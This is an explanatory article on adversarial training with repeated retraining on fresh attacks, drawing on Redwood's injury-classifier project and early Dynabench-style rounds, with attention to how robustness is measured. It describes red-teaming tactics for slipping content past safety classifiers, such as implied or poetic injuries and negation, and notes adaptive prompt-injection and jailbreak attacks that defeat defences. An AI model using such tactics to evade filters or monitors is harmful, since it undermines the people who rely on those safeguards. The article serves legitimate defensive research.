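# Frequent Retraining on Fresh Adversarial Examples

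## What retraining on fresh adversarial examples involves

Adversarial training is a family of methods for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. People or programs attack the model, and its developers train it further on the attacks that worked. They may repeat this as often as their resources allow. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model get it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines it slightly more narrowly, as a modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. With text, people often write such inputs from scratch instead of modifying existing ones.

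Natural language inference supplies harmless examples. In this task, a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage implies the statement. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) showed paid online workers a passage about the physicist Michael Faraday, and one worker wrote, "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts." The passage implies this, but the model got it wrong. The sentence is an adversarial example, and the worker who wrote it is a red-teamer, a person or program that looks for a model's failures by attacking it. The target model is whichever model the red-teamers attack while producing examples. In this experiment it was initially RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on three existing collections of inference problems.

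An attack tactic is a reusable method for making adversarial examples. One hypothetical tactic for the same task is "write a true statement that forces the reader to count people the passage mentions separately". This works on any passage about a family or a crowd, so a single tactic can yield hundreds of examples. A model trained on ten of them may still fail on others.

### The loop

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, present a web platform for attacking language models over repeated rounds. Projects differ in the details, but a round goes roughly like this:

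1. Red-teamers attack the target model, usually seeing its answer after each try. Wallace and colleagues paid a bonus for every example that fooled the model and survived the next step.
2. Other people check the labels, that is, the answers that the red-teamers claim are correct. In the same experiment at least three workers labelled each example without seeing the original label. If they disagreed, two more joined in, and the example stayed only if four of the five agreed.
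3. The developers add the confirmed examples to the training set. Some projects also keep valid attempts that failed to fool the model.
4. They retrain the model.
5. They put the retrained model in place of the old target.
6. The red-teamers attack again.

Without the label check, a red-teamer could earn bonuses by insisting on wrong answers, and retraining would then teach the model those answers.

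### One large update or many small ones

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 checked examples. It could collect them all against a fixed target and then retrain once, or it could retrain and update the target after every 500 examples, twenty times in all. Under the second schedule, red-teamers write every example after the first 500 against an updated model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed comparing the two schedules in September 2022, after its contractors had reused simple tactics against a classifier that it updated only once. Wallace and colleagues had already run a controlled comparison of fixed and updated targets on the inference task.

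Frequent updates are meant to encourage red-teamers to find new tactics. Against a fixed target, a tactic that works on the first day still works on the last, so a red-teamer paid per success has little reason to look for another, and the 10,000 examples may contain only a handful of tactics. Automated attackers have the same problem. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker trained to maximise reward can keep exploiting one successful rewording, so generating more attacks need not increase coverage. (A prompt injection is instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, meant to make it act against its user.) Retraining removes the reward for repeating a tactic, provided the model learns to resist that tactic.

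That condition matters because a batch of 500 may contain too few uses of any one tactic for the model to learn from. Each update also takes computing time, and successful attacks get harder to find as the target improves, so collecting the same number of examples probably won't take the same number of hours. Frequent updating isn't the only way to try to reduce repetition. He and colleagues attack a frozen model and reward their automated attacker for using strategies that its earlier attacks don't cover. They train the defended model on the results afterwards.

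According to *PIPETTE* (2026), a common practice for prompt injection in both industry and research is to run an automated red-teamer against a base model, then update the model on the injections that succeeded. At the other extreme, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, 2026) describes an OpenAI system in which the attacker trains against a population of defenders while the defenders are also training.

### Keeping the earlier rounds

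Cumulative training means retraining on the data from all rounds so far. Wallace and colleagues did this after every round. The hate-speech project on Dynabench did too, training each new target model on the original data plus the data from all earlier rounds.

Training on only the newest batch takes less compute, but it can undo earlier fixes. Training adjusts the same weights that hold those fixes, and without old examples in the batch, the model isn't penalised for losing them. Suppose round one teaches a model to handle tactic A, and the red-teamers move on to tactic B. If round two trains only on B, A may start working again, the red-teamers may return to it, and round three may then repair A at the expense of B. Kiela and colleagues call this risk cyclical "progress". They advise testing every new model on the data from all rounds and on good fixed test sets, perhaps giving recent rounds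 more weight.

Ordinary data can drop out of the training mixture in the same way. Kiela and colleagues cite a question-answering experiment in which training only on adversarial examples made the model worse at ordinary questions. Training on both kinds of example maintained or slightly improved the original performance. They add that this might not hold if one kind greatly outnumbered the other, which could happen after many rounds of attack.

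### What the measures can hide

The fooling rate is the share of attempts that deceive the target model and that human checkers confirm as valid. On Dynabench's first four tasks, it ranged from 33% for language inference to 44% for hate speech, though Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing tasks because the interfaces and target models differed. Comparing rounds is also risky, because the rate can fall when the model improves, when red-teamers get tired, or when less skilled people replace them. Wallace and colleagues saw the rate change between rounds even against a fixed target model, which they attributed to differences between workers. The rate also doesn't show whether the successful attempts used many tactics or repeated one.

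For systems that generate text or take actions, researchers more often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the behaviour the attacker wants. This rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If an attack works with probability *p* on one try, it works at least once in *K* independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a published comparison of two jailbreak methods (a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse). One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first was in effect allowed 392 responses per request and the second only one. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a milder effect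 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Average success across five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. These averages also combined tasks with very different consequences, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program.

A person or a program also has to judge whether each attack succeeded. The measured success rate will be, on average, *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rate is 60% for one system, where *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3, and 46% for the other, where *t* is 0.76 and *f* is 0.16. The same problem seems likely in before-and-after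 comparisons of a single model, since retraining can change how the model phrases its answers and so how often the judge errs.

Requests that aren't really harmful distort the number too. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden political requests from a published test set against OpenAI's policy. They found that complying with one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly fine.

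The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that a classifier passes as harmless. A classifier that blocks everything has a rate of zero. The rate also depends on where the harmful inputs came from. A classifier might miss one in a thousand of those that turn up by chance, but most of those that a determined red-teamer writes. Small samples can also make the rate look too low, because a classifier with a true rate of 1% has about a one-in-twenty chance of missing nothing in 300 harmful inputs.

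Some experiments record how long a red-teamer needs per success. This comes closer to measuring the effort an attack takes, which is what a defender cares about. Kiela and colleagues report that in the question-answering work, the time per valid example went up as the target got stronger. But an average over all successes mixes the hours it takes to discover a tactic with the minutes it takes to reuse it. Better tools can also reduce the time with no change in the model, and when the red-teamer is a program, the time depends heavily on the hardware.

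Measures of robustness need to be checked against errors on ordinary inputs, because a model that refuses everything can look robust. He and colleagues therefore report three numbers for AI agents: how often attacks succeed, how often the agent still finishes the user's task under attack, and how often it does so without an attack. Sources disagree about how much adversarial training reduces performance on ordinary inputs. Vassilev and colleagues write that it usually lowers the accuracy of predictive models, such as image classifiers, on clean data. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, say that developers who make a concerted effort can avoid any noticeable loss on other tasks. Both claims may well be right because they concern different kinds of system, though the second is Google DeepMind's account of its own model.

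### Three tests of robustness

"The retrained model resists attack" can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that the model now handles replays of old attacks. A stronger claim is that it handles new uses of a known tactic, meaning unseen examples that follow a recipe it was trained on. If such new uses almost never succeed, the tactic is closed off. The strongest claim is that the model withstands adaptive attacks, which attackers develop or adjust against the defended model itself after its last update. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) illustrates the difference between non-adaptive and adaptive attacks. Its non-adaptive attacker reuses a fixed page without knowing the defence, while its adaptive attacker uses feedback to refine the attack for each defence separately.

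New attacks can succeed far more often than known ones. CAISI tested an agent built on a Claude model from October 2024 and found that the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then developed new attacks against that model on some of the tasks and tried them on other tasks, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success for most of the twelve.

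He and colleagues report a smaller gap for one model, with success rates of 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, using the most successful attack against each defence. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they chose for being vulnerable, so the choice of cases may explain some of the difference. They also report that their own defence kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, which is encouraging, although other adaptive attacks might succeed more often.

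In a hypothetical example, a gardening forum has a filter that removes adverts. Red-teamers get 200 adverts past it using one tactic, writing each advert as a customer's question. The forum then retrains the filter on all 200.

| Test (200 attempts each) | Got past the old filter | Got past the retrained filter |
|---|---|---|
| The same 200 adverts, replayed | 200 (100%) | 2 (1%) |
| New adverts written as questions | 120 (60%) | 6 (3%) |
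| Adaptive attacks, any tactic | 124 (62%) | 116 (58%) |

The top row shows 100% because the forum kept only the adverts that had worked. On its own, that row misleadingly suggests that retraining nearly solved the problem. The middle row shows a real gain, because the filter now catches questions it has never seen and the tactic is mostly closed off. But after only an afternoon with the new filter, the red-teamers found that it lets through adverts written as complaints about a rival product. If the forum retrains on those 116 successes, a good score on replaying them will be a poor guide to what the red-teamers can find next.

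## The Redwood Research injury classifier, updated once during collection

Redwood's proposal for frequent retraining came out of a project that fell well short of its goal. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a system that would never make one particular kind of mistake, however hard someone tried to provoke it. They were thinking of future AI systems for which a single failure could be catastrophic, even if average performance was good. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used a sentence of fiction in which a character is injured.

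### The task

The system takes three sentences of fan fiction and adds a fourth. The new sentence must not introduce a physical injury or reveal that an earlier injury was worse than it seemed. Injury includes anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, as well as illness and death.

A generator model proposes a sentence. A second model, the classifier, reads all four sentences (together, a "snippet") and outputs a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the new sentence contains an injury. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and the generator proposes another, up to 100 times. Only the classifier went through adversarial training. It had 304 million parameters, which was small even in 2022.

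No program could reliably decide whether a snippet described someone being injured, so people labelled all the data. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, told podcast host Daniel Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that this made the task more realistic, since developers of powerful AI will also have to rely on slow and fuzzy human judgement. It also made attacks labour-intensive, because a program could alter a snippet until the classifier passed it, but a person still had to check that the altered snippet contained an injury.

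The baseline classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, about 10% of them injurious. The researchers then attacked it in three stages.

### Three stages of attack

| Stage | Snippets added to training | Share labelled injurious | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1,492 | 46% | Contractors wrote snippets from scratch |
| Paraphrased | 12,514 | 21% | GPT-3 reworded the manual examples |
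| Tool-assisted | 4,904 | 62% | Contractors edited injurious snippets with software help |

In the manual stage, contractors typed snippets into a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it described an injury. Other people then labelled the submissions and found an injury in fewer than half of them. The rest still went into the training set with the labels these people had given them.

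Partway through this stage, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the target with a model trained on some of the manual examples, hoping to make later examples more diverse. This was a small version of what Redwood later recommended.

The researchers had GPT-3 paraphrase each manual example many times, discarded the versions the classifier caught, and continued until five to ten got past it. Labellers found that most of these no longer described an injury. A paraphrase usually keeps the idea of the original, so this stage probably added many examples but few new tactics.

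The tool-assisted stage was the strongest attack. Contractors started from a snippet that contained an injury and edited it until the score dropped below 0.05. The software highlighted the words most likely to affect the score. Clicking on a word listed plausible replacements in order of how far each would lower the score, and the contractor had to pick ones that left the injury in place. The researchers again changed the target model once, partway through, and collected the remaining examples against the stronger model.

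Contractors faced several versions of the classifier over the whole project, but only two while using the best tools. Based on the shares in the table, the stage with the best tools supplied about 3,000 of the roughly 6,400 injurious examples in the adversarial training data. Training was cumulative throughout.

### Two tactics that contractors reused

Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied some of the contractors, says it chose people with a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning, and the patience to keep attacking the model. Their first ideas, such as euphemisms and double negatives, failed. After much experimentation they found several tactics that worked, and the company describes two of them.

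A writer can imply an injury by saying that something has to happen for a character to escape harm, and then saying that it didn't happen. The reader infers the harm, though no sentence describes it. A writer can also describe an injury poetically, conveying something like bleeding through colour and texture while avoiding the words that usually go with violence.

Once the team found a line of attack that worked, it could "double down and explore various related strategies", which was a sensible way to produce examples against a target that changed only once per stage. Surge AI gives no counts, so it isn't clear how much of the data came from these two tactics, but Ziegler likewise told Filan that the contractors relied on a handful of strategies and that there were almost certainly others.

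It's also unclear what counts as one tactic. A classifier might learn a narrow one, such as "write about a countdown that runs out", from a small batch, but "imply the injury" is so broad that resisting it comes close to understanding stories. Ziegler and colleagues print one randomly selected tool-assisted example against each of their four final classifiers, and in all four the reader has to infer the injury. One of these examples got past the classifier that had trained on all three stages of attack. Four examples are very few, but the paper also describes most of the contractors' examples as indirect. The broad tactic still worked at the end, whatever the classifier had learned about particular kinds of implication.

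### What the training achieved

For the final experiments, the researchers trained four classifiers: the baseline, one with the manual examples added, one with the paraphrases added too, and one with the tool-assisted examples as well. They removed one ordinary snippet for each adversarial one they added, so all four classifiers trained on the same number of snippets. Comparing the classifiers shows what each kind of data contributed, but not what the changes of target contributed, since no classifier trained on data collected without those changes.

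The researchers also set much stricter thresholds than the 0.05 contractors had used. They looked for the lowest threshold that didn't noticeably reduce the quality of the stories, and settled on values between 0.0017 and 0.0021. At that level the classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, yet human raters preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49% to 50% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. A story can continue in many equally good ways, so rejecting many harmless sentences barely reduces quality. Ziegler agreed with Filan that this probably wouldn't hold for a task with fewer good answers.

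| | Baseline | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per successful attack, with the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Minutes per successful attack, without it | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |
| Injuries missed in ordinary snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless ordinary snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. To measure attack times with the tool, Ziegler and colleagues gave each contractor a randomly chosen classifier each day without saying which one it was. They then divided the total time by the number of successes that checkers confirmed. This avoids some of the problems with time measurements, since the same people attacked all the classifiers over the same two weeks. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time per success, with or without the tool.

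A doubling is a real gain, but modest for a project that aimed to eliminate failures, since a contractor could still break the final classifier about twice an hour. The average also depends on what contractors were willing to submit, and many of their submissions were borderline. Two labellers disagreed on about 10% of the adversarial test snippets, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, labellers couldn't answer "Unsure" for the test data, so they labelled some doubtful cases as injuries.

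On ordinary data, the four classifiers missed two or three injuries each, which left adversarial training almost no room to help. The strict threshold alone had already cut the rate of injuries in the system's output from about 2.4% to 0.003%, before the classifier trained on any attack data. Two misses out of 2,447 are also compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so even a large improvement could have gone unnoticed. The final classifier caught the one clear injury among the misses, a mention of a character who had died, but missed an ambiguous remark about someone not looking well, which the baseline had caught.

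A better sign came from testing each classifier on the attacks made against the others. The final classifier caught most of the attacks on earlier ones. This alone isn't strong evidence, because contractors had kept only the snippets that fooled one specific model, and any other model would be expected to catch some of them. But attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which should have caught many of them if retraining had merely moved the weak spots around. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that the remaining failures were mostly old ones, and that training had removed some weaknesses without adding many.

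These tests used new snippets, so they go beyond replaying old attacks. But the same pool of contractors made them with the same tool, and probably with the same handful of tactics. After the paper came out, a Redwood researcher with different habits did better, using the rewriting tool to make a snippet in about 40 minutes. It contains a sentence that unambiguously describes a character's death and then moves on to military equipment. The classifier gave the snippet a score of 0.001, roughly half the threshold for rejection. The training data contained few examples like it because contractors had rarely produced them.

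### The argument for updating more often

Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), described this failure in a September post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He said that the original announcement had been too positive and that the classifier wasn't robust. He also offered "informed speculation" about what might have gone better. One suggestion was to update the model much more often, so that tactics such as implied injury might stop working and contractors would have to look for others.

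dmz suspected that much of the measured gain in robustness came from the classifier learning to give strangely worded text higher scores. Tool-assisted snippets tend to read strangely, because a contractor has accepted one odd replacement after another for its effect on the score. In the training data, 62% of these snippets were injurious, compared with 10% of ordinary ones, so strange wording was itself evidence of an injury. A classifier could use this evidence to reduce its errors in training without getting any better at working out who got hurt. It would then catch new tool-assisted snippets but miss the same injury in smooth prose.

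Frequent retraining is supposed to remove the shortcut. Once the classifier gives high scores to strange wording, strangely worded snippets no longer get through, and contractors have to write more naturally. The next round of data has fewer telltale signs, and the classifier learns whichever ones remain. If this continues long enough, the successful attacks become indistinguishable from ordinary stories except for the injury, so the classifier can improve only by getting better at detecting injuries.

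The attack times are some evidence that the classifier learned more than how to spot the marks the tool leaves behind. The time needed to get a snippet past it without the tool rose from 20 minutes to 44, but should have stayed about the same if the classifier had learned only those marks. Manual examples may well have marks of their own, though, such as the habits of particular writers.

Both parts of the argument need attackers who can still fool the classifier as it improves. If contractors can't write anything that reads naturally and also gets past the classifier, the rounds stop producing data, and the classifier may be robust only against those contractors. dmz also makes this point and expects the problem to persist all the way to much more powerful AI. More updates would therefore have needed better tools or better-trained attackers.

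Another worry is that when a tactic stopped working, contractors might keep it and make the injury vaguer, whereas the argument assumes they'd look for a new tactic. There's some evidence that this happened. One researcher rated ten snippets against each classifier for how severe and how certain the injury was, without knowing which classifier each had targeted. The ratings tended to be lower for the more heavily trained classifiers. Ziegler and colleagues also say that contractors produced borderline examples particularly when attacking the more robust models. The instructions encouraged this, since contractors had to push the score as low as they could while keeping an injury of some kind. With the same instructions, twenty updates might have made the injuries more doubtful each time. dmz separately suggests rewarding contractors for the most egregious failures they can find, and frequent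 updates would probably need a change like that.

Computing time doesn't seem to have prevented more frequent retraining. Each training run took 12 hours on a single graphics processor. At 13 to 26 minutes per success, 100 successful attacks take 22 to 43 hours of contractor time, so a retrained model could have been ready for every batch of 100. The researchers did try 25 combinations of settings for each final classifier, and repeating that search every few days would have taken a lot of computing, but they could have kept the same settings during collection and searched again at the end.

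### How much the classifier learned from the attacks

All of this assumes that the classifier learns from each batch, which the team's follow-up analysis casts doubt on. In a post, dmz reports that with a cut-off of 0.5 (flagging a snippet only if the estimated probability of injury is above 50%), the classifier labelled more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted snippets as harmless, although 79% of those in the training set were labelled injurious. (The paper's figure is 62%. The difference may come from snippets labelled "Unsure", which the researchers treated as injurious in training.) dmz presents this as a quick analysis and concludes that the models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

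This seems to conflict with the paper's appendix, where Ziegler and colleagues report very low miss rates on held-out data of the kinds each classifier had trained on. The two results are consistent if the paper's figures use the strict thresholds, as its main results do. A snippet that scores 0.01 counts as caught at a threshold of 0.002 but as missed at 0.5. After training, most tool-assisted snippets seem to have scored in between. The classifier had raised its scores enough for a very cautious filter to block the snippets, but it still rated an injury as unlikely.

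The classifier hadn't fully learned the shortcut of using telltale signs to flag tool-assisted snippets. If it had learned to recognise those snippets perfectly and nothing else, its best estimate for each one would have been the share of them that are injurious, which is well above 0.5 on either figure. Nearly all of them scored below 0.5. But because the threshold was so low, a small and unreliable rise in the scores of odd-looking text could still account for much of the measured robustness.

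Ziegler and colleagues also tried showing the classifier its adversarial examples three to five times as often, and the effect was "close to zero". That makes it less likely that ordinary data had drowned out the attacks, although tool-assisted snippets made up only about 3% of the final training set. The researchers expected a larger model to do better, but thought the overall situation would probably stay the same.

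The proposal depends on whether a few hundred examples would have raised a tactic's scores above 0.05, the limit for submitting a snippet during collection. Contractors would then have had to abandon the tactic, even if the classifier still rated the injury as unlikely. Results at 0.5 and near 0.002 don't show whether this would have happened. But if 5,000 tool-assisted snippets had such a weak effect, expecting the classifier to respond quickly to a batch of 100 seems optimistic.

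### Five tactics under two schedules

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the speed of learning. Suppose red-teamers know five tactics, A to E, and use them 60%, 20%, 10%, 6% and 4% of the time. A tactic stops working once the model has trained on 100 examples of it, and it stays that way because training is cumulative. Red-teamers then divide their effort among the remaining tactics in the same relative proportions.

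If the developer retrains after every 100 examples, the running totals look like this:

| Examples collected | A | B | C | D | E | Closed off after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 | None |
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 20 | 12 | 8 | A |
| 300 | 120 | 90 | 45 | 27 | 18 | A |
| 400 | 120 | 140 | 70 | 42 | 28 | A, B |
| 500 | 120 | 140 | 120 | 72 | 48 | A, B, C |
| 600 | 120 | 140 | 120 | 132 | 88 | A, B, C, D |
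| 700 | 120 | 140 | 120 | 132 | 188 | All five |

Suppose the developer updates the target once, after 500 examples, and trains the final model after 700. The first 500 examples contain 300 uses of A, 200 more than necessary, and 100 of B. After the update, neither tactic works. The last 200 examples bring the totals to 150 for C, 90 for D and 60 for E, so the final model resists A, B and C but is still vulnerable to D and E.

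With no update during collection, 700 examples would close off only A and B. Closing off E would take 2,500 examples, because only 4% of them would use it. If the developer with a single update made the model trained at 700 examples the new target and collected another 100, it would close off D and E as well. In this example, most of the benefit comes from the first one or two updates, and further updates add less.

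Frequent retraining may not produce a more robust final model if the model learns more slowly. Suppose it needs 400 examples of a tactic to learn to resist it. With retraining every 100 examples, the model resists A after 700 examples, but it has seen only 290 examples of B when the budget of 1,000 runs out. With one update at 500 examples and final training at 1,000, it has seen 600 examples of A and 200 of B. Both final models therefore resist only A, though the frequent schedule has collected more examples of the rarer tactics, which would help with a larger budget.

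Redwood's classifier may have learned even more slowly. If its contractors had used five tactics in these proportions, the most common one would have accounted for about 1,800 of the roughly 3,000 injurious tool-assisted snippets. Yet almost none of the held-out snippets scored above 0.5 afterwards. The classifier learned much faster by the looser standard of the strict filter, so the example doesn't show which case Redwood was in.

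The example also leaves out the best reason for updating often, which is that red-teamers under pressure might invent a sixth tactic. It ignores the possibility that training on one tactic helps against another, which would favour whichever schedule collects the more useful examples early. It also treats all 1,000 examples as equally easy to get, although Redwood's timings suggest that examples against a retrained model take longer to find.

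### After the project

Redwood didn't rerun the injury project with more updates. In a comment under the post, Ziegler explained that making all the changes he had suggested would have meant more or less starting over. The team expected to learn faster on simpler tasks where a program could check for failures, so that a round of attack and retraining wouldn't have to wait for contractors. dmz's list of questions for that work includes how important frequent updates are and whether fewer batches of more diverse examples could work as well. Redwood doesn't seem to have published an answer to either question. The closest is the earlier comparison by Wallace and colleagues, which ran for far more rounds than Redwood's contractors saw.

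## Early experiments with a few rounds of human attack

Between 2019 and 2021, before Redwood did similar work, researchers at Facebook AI Research and several universities had people attack a classifier, retrained it and repeated the process for three or four rounds. The language models they used are tiny by today's standards. In each project the target got harder to fool. It's less clear how much of that came from updating the target during collection, because none of these projects also collected data against a fixed target.

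### Three rounds against an offensive-language classifier

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) set out to build a classifier that flags messages people wouldn't send in a friendly chat with a stranger. They began with BERT, a 2018 language model, and fine-tuned it on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, a tenth of which were offensive.

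Paid online workers then tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would mark as safe. They could score up to five points per game, with two tries for each point, and they saw the classifier's result after each try. The points had no cash value. Half the time, the researchers also suggested a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to keep the messages varied.

Each round produced 1,000 successful messages. The researchers kept 800 for training, added nine harmless messages for each offensive one, and retrained on these messages, the data from all earlier rounds, and the Wikipedia comments. From the second round on, a message counted only if it fooled both the original classifier and the newest one. For comparison, the researchers had workers write 3,000 offensive messages with no classifier to fool, and trained on those in three equal steps.

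The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of flagged messages that really are offensive and *R* is the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags. A0 is the original classifier. A1 to A3 were trained on one, two and three rounds of attacks, and S1 to S3 were trained on the same amounts of data written without a classifier to attack.

| Test messages | A0 | S1 | S2 | S3 | A1 | A2 | A3 |
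|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 attacks | 0 | 51.7 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0 | 10.8 | 26.4 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0 | 12.3 | 17.1 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |
| Written with no target | 68.1 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |

The zeros are by design, since a message entered round 2, for instance, only if A0 and A1 had both missed it. The fairest comparison between the two kinds of training data is A1 against the S models on round 3, since none of them trained on those attacks or served as the target for them. A1, trained on one round of attacks, scored 32.1, while S3, trained on three times as many offensive messages, scored 13.7. Workers who had no model to fool relied much more on swearing, which A0 could already recognise.

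Cumulative training kept the earlier defences in place, and A3 handled round 1's attacks about as well as A2 did. But the classifier learned less from each new round. Out of 100 unseen attacks from the latest round each version had trained on, A1 caught 70, A2 caught 57 and A3 caught 50, even though A3 had trained on 800 other examples from that round.

Retraining also made the classifier more likely to flag messages in general. On Wikipedia comments, the share of its flags that were correct fell from 85% for A0 to 71% for A3. This may explain some of the gain against attacks, especially as the harmless messages came from a collection of small talk about people's interests, and nobody tried to write harmless messages that looked offensive.

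Workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Dinan and colleagues also report that A0, which never changed, missed 74% of the messages in round 1, 76% in round 2 and 83% in round 3, so the workers weren't getting worse. The newest classifier missed only 32% in round 2 and 19% in round 3.

These figures also give a rough idea of what updating the target achieved. In round 2, A1 caught 59% of the messages that fooled A0. In round 3, A2 caught 78% of the messages that fooled A0. If workers had kept attacking A0, all these messages would have counted as successes, so most of the new data would have been attacks that a retrained model could already catch. The share might have been even higher, because workers would have had less reason to change tactics that worked. These figures don't show how much updating improved the final classifier,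 because a model can also learn from examples it already gets right.

At least one tactic, negation, seems to have survived two rounds of retraining. The word "not" appeared in 3% of the messages written with no target, about 6% of the attacks in each of the first two rounds, and 10% in the third. Counting one word is a crude measure of negation, but there's no sign that workers were giving up on it.

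The researchers then changed the task so that workers saw part of a conversation and had to add an offensive reply that A0 and A3 both marked as safe. The average score went back up to 2.89, because a reply that looks harmless on its own can be rude in context. In one example, someone mentions that they love to read, and the reply is that reading the menu doesn't count. (The paper also reports that 77% of these replies got past both classifiers, which would imply a score above 4, so one of the figures is probably wrong.) Training on more single messages wouldn't have fixed this weakness. When the researchers trained on the new attacks, a classifier that could see the conversation scored 66.4, and one that couldn't scored 59.0.

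### Falling error rates in two larger projects

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the same loop to natural language inference. A worker saw a passage and a label (definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither) and tried to write a statement that fitted the label but that the target would misclassify. A success counted only if two other people agreed with the label. The three rounds produced about 163,000 training examples, including attempts that hadn't fooled the target.

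The hate-speech project on Dynabench ran for four rounds. Twenty trained annotators wrote about 10,000 entries per round, some hateful and some harmless, and tried to get the target model to mislabel both kinds (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020, *Learning from the Worst*).

| Project and round | Target model | Conditions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, 1 | BERT | Wikipedia passages, up to 5 tries each | 18.3% |
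| Inference, 2 | Several RoBERTa models, with round 1 data | Up to 10 tries, higher pay | 8.1% |
| Inference, 3 | The same, with round 2 data added | News, fiction, debates and other texts added, higher pay | 8.6% |
| Hate speech, 1 | RoBERTa, with 11 existing datasets | Annotators free to attack as they like | 54.7% |
| Hate speech, 2 | Round 1 data added | List of known weaknesses; half the entries are edits of others | 34.3% |
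| Hate speech, 3 | Round 2 data added | Entries inspired by real hateful posts | 27.8% |
| Hate speech, 4 | Round 3 data added | The same, with a target group for each annotator | 27.7% |

The error rate roughly halved in both projects, mostly after the first update. We can't credit retraining with the whole fall, because most of the rest of the set-up also changed from round to round.

### What else changed between rounds

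In the inference project, the researchers switched from BERT to RoBERTa, a stronger model, when they added the first round of attacks. Tests of different models on each round's attacks show how much the switch could matter. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would score 33%.

| Model and training data | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
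| BERT, existing data | 0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| BERT, round 1 added | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| BERT, rounds 1 and 2 added | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| BERT, all three rounds added | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |
| RoBERTa, existing data | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

RoBERTa answered 47.6% of the round 1 attacks correctly without training on any adversarial data, while BERT answered 44.2% correctly after training on about 17,000 examples from that round. The comparison slightly favors RoBERTa, since workers had selected these attacks because they fooled BERT. Even so, the change of model could explain much of the fall from 18.3% to 8.1%.

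The BERT rows avoid this problem because they all use the same type of model. In these rows, training on data from one round helped little against the next round's attacks. Training on round 1 raised accuracy on round 2's attacks by less than four points, and on round 3's by half a point. Later data helped more against earlier attacks, with the addition of round 2 raising accuracy on round 1's attacks from 44% to 57%.

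The limit on tries probably affected the error rate too. A worker kept trying until the target made a mistake or the tries ran out. A higher limit adds attempts on passages where the worker is stuck, so the rate per attempt can fall even if the model stays the same. In round 3, the new kinds of text made the overall rate higher than on Wikipedia passages alone, where it fell to 6.9%.

Attacks that needed reasoning about numbers, such as working out someone's age from dates, did become less common. In samples of 500 successful attacks per round, their share went from 38% to 32% and then to 10%. (The text of the paper gives 17% for the last round, but its average over all rounds fits 10%.) The training clearly helped with numbers, since RoBERTa's score on a separate test of numerical reasoning rose from 62% to 81% once it had trained on all three rounds. But the share may have fallen because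 the fiction and debates added in round 3 contained fewer dates than Wikipedia does.

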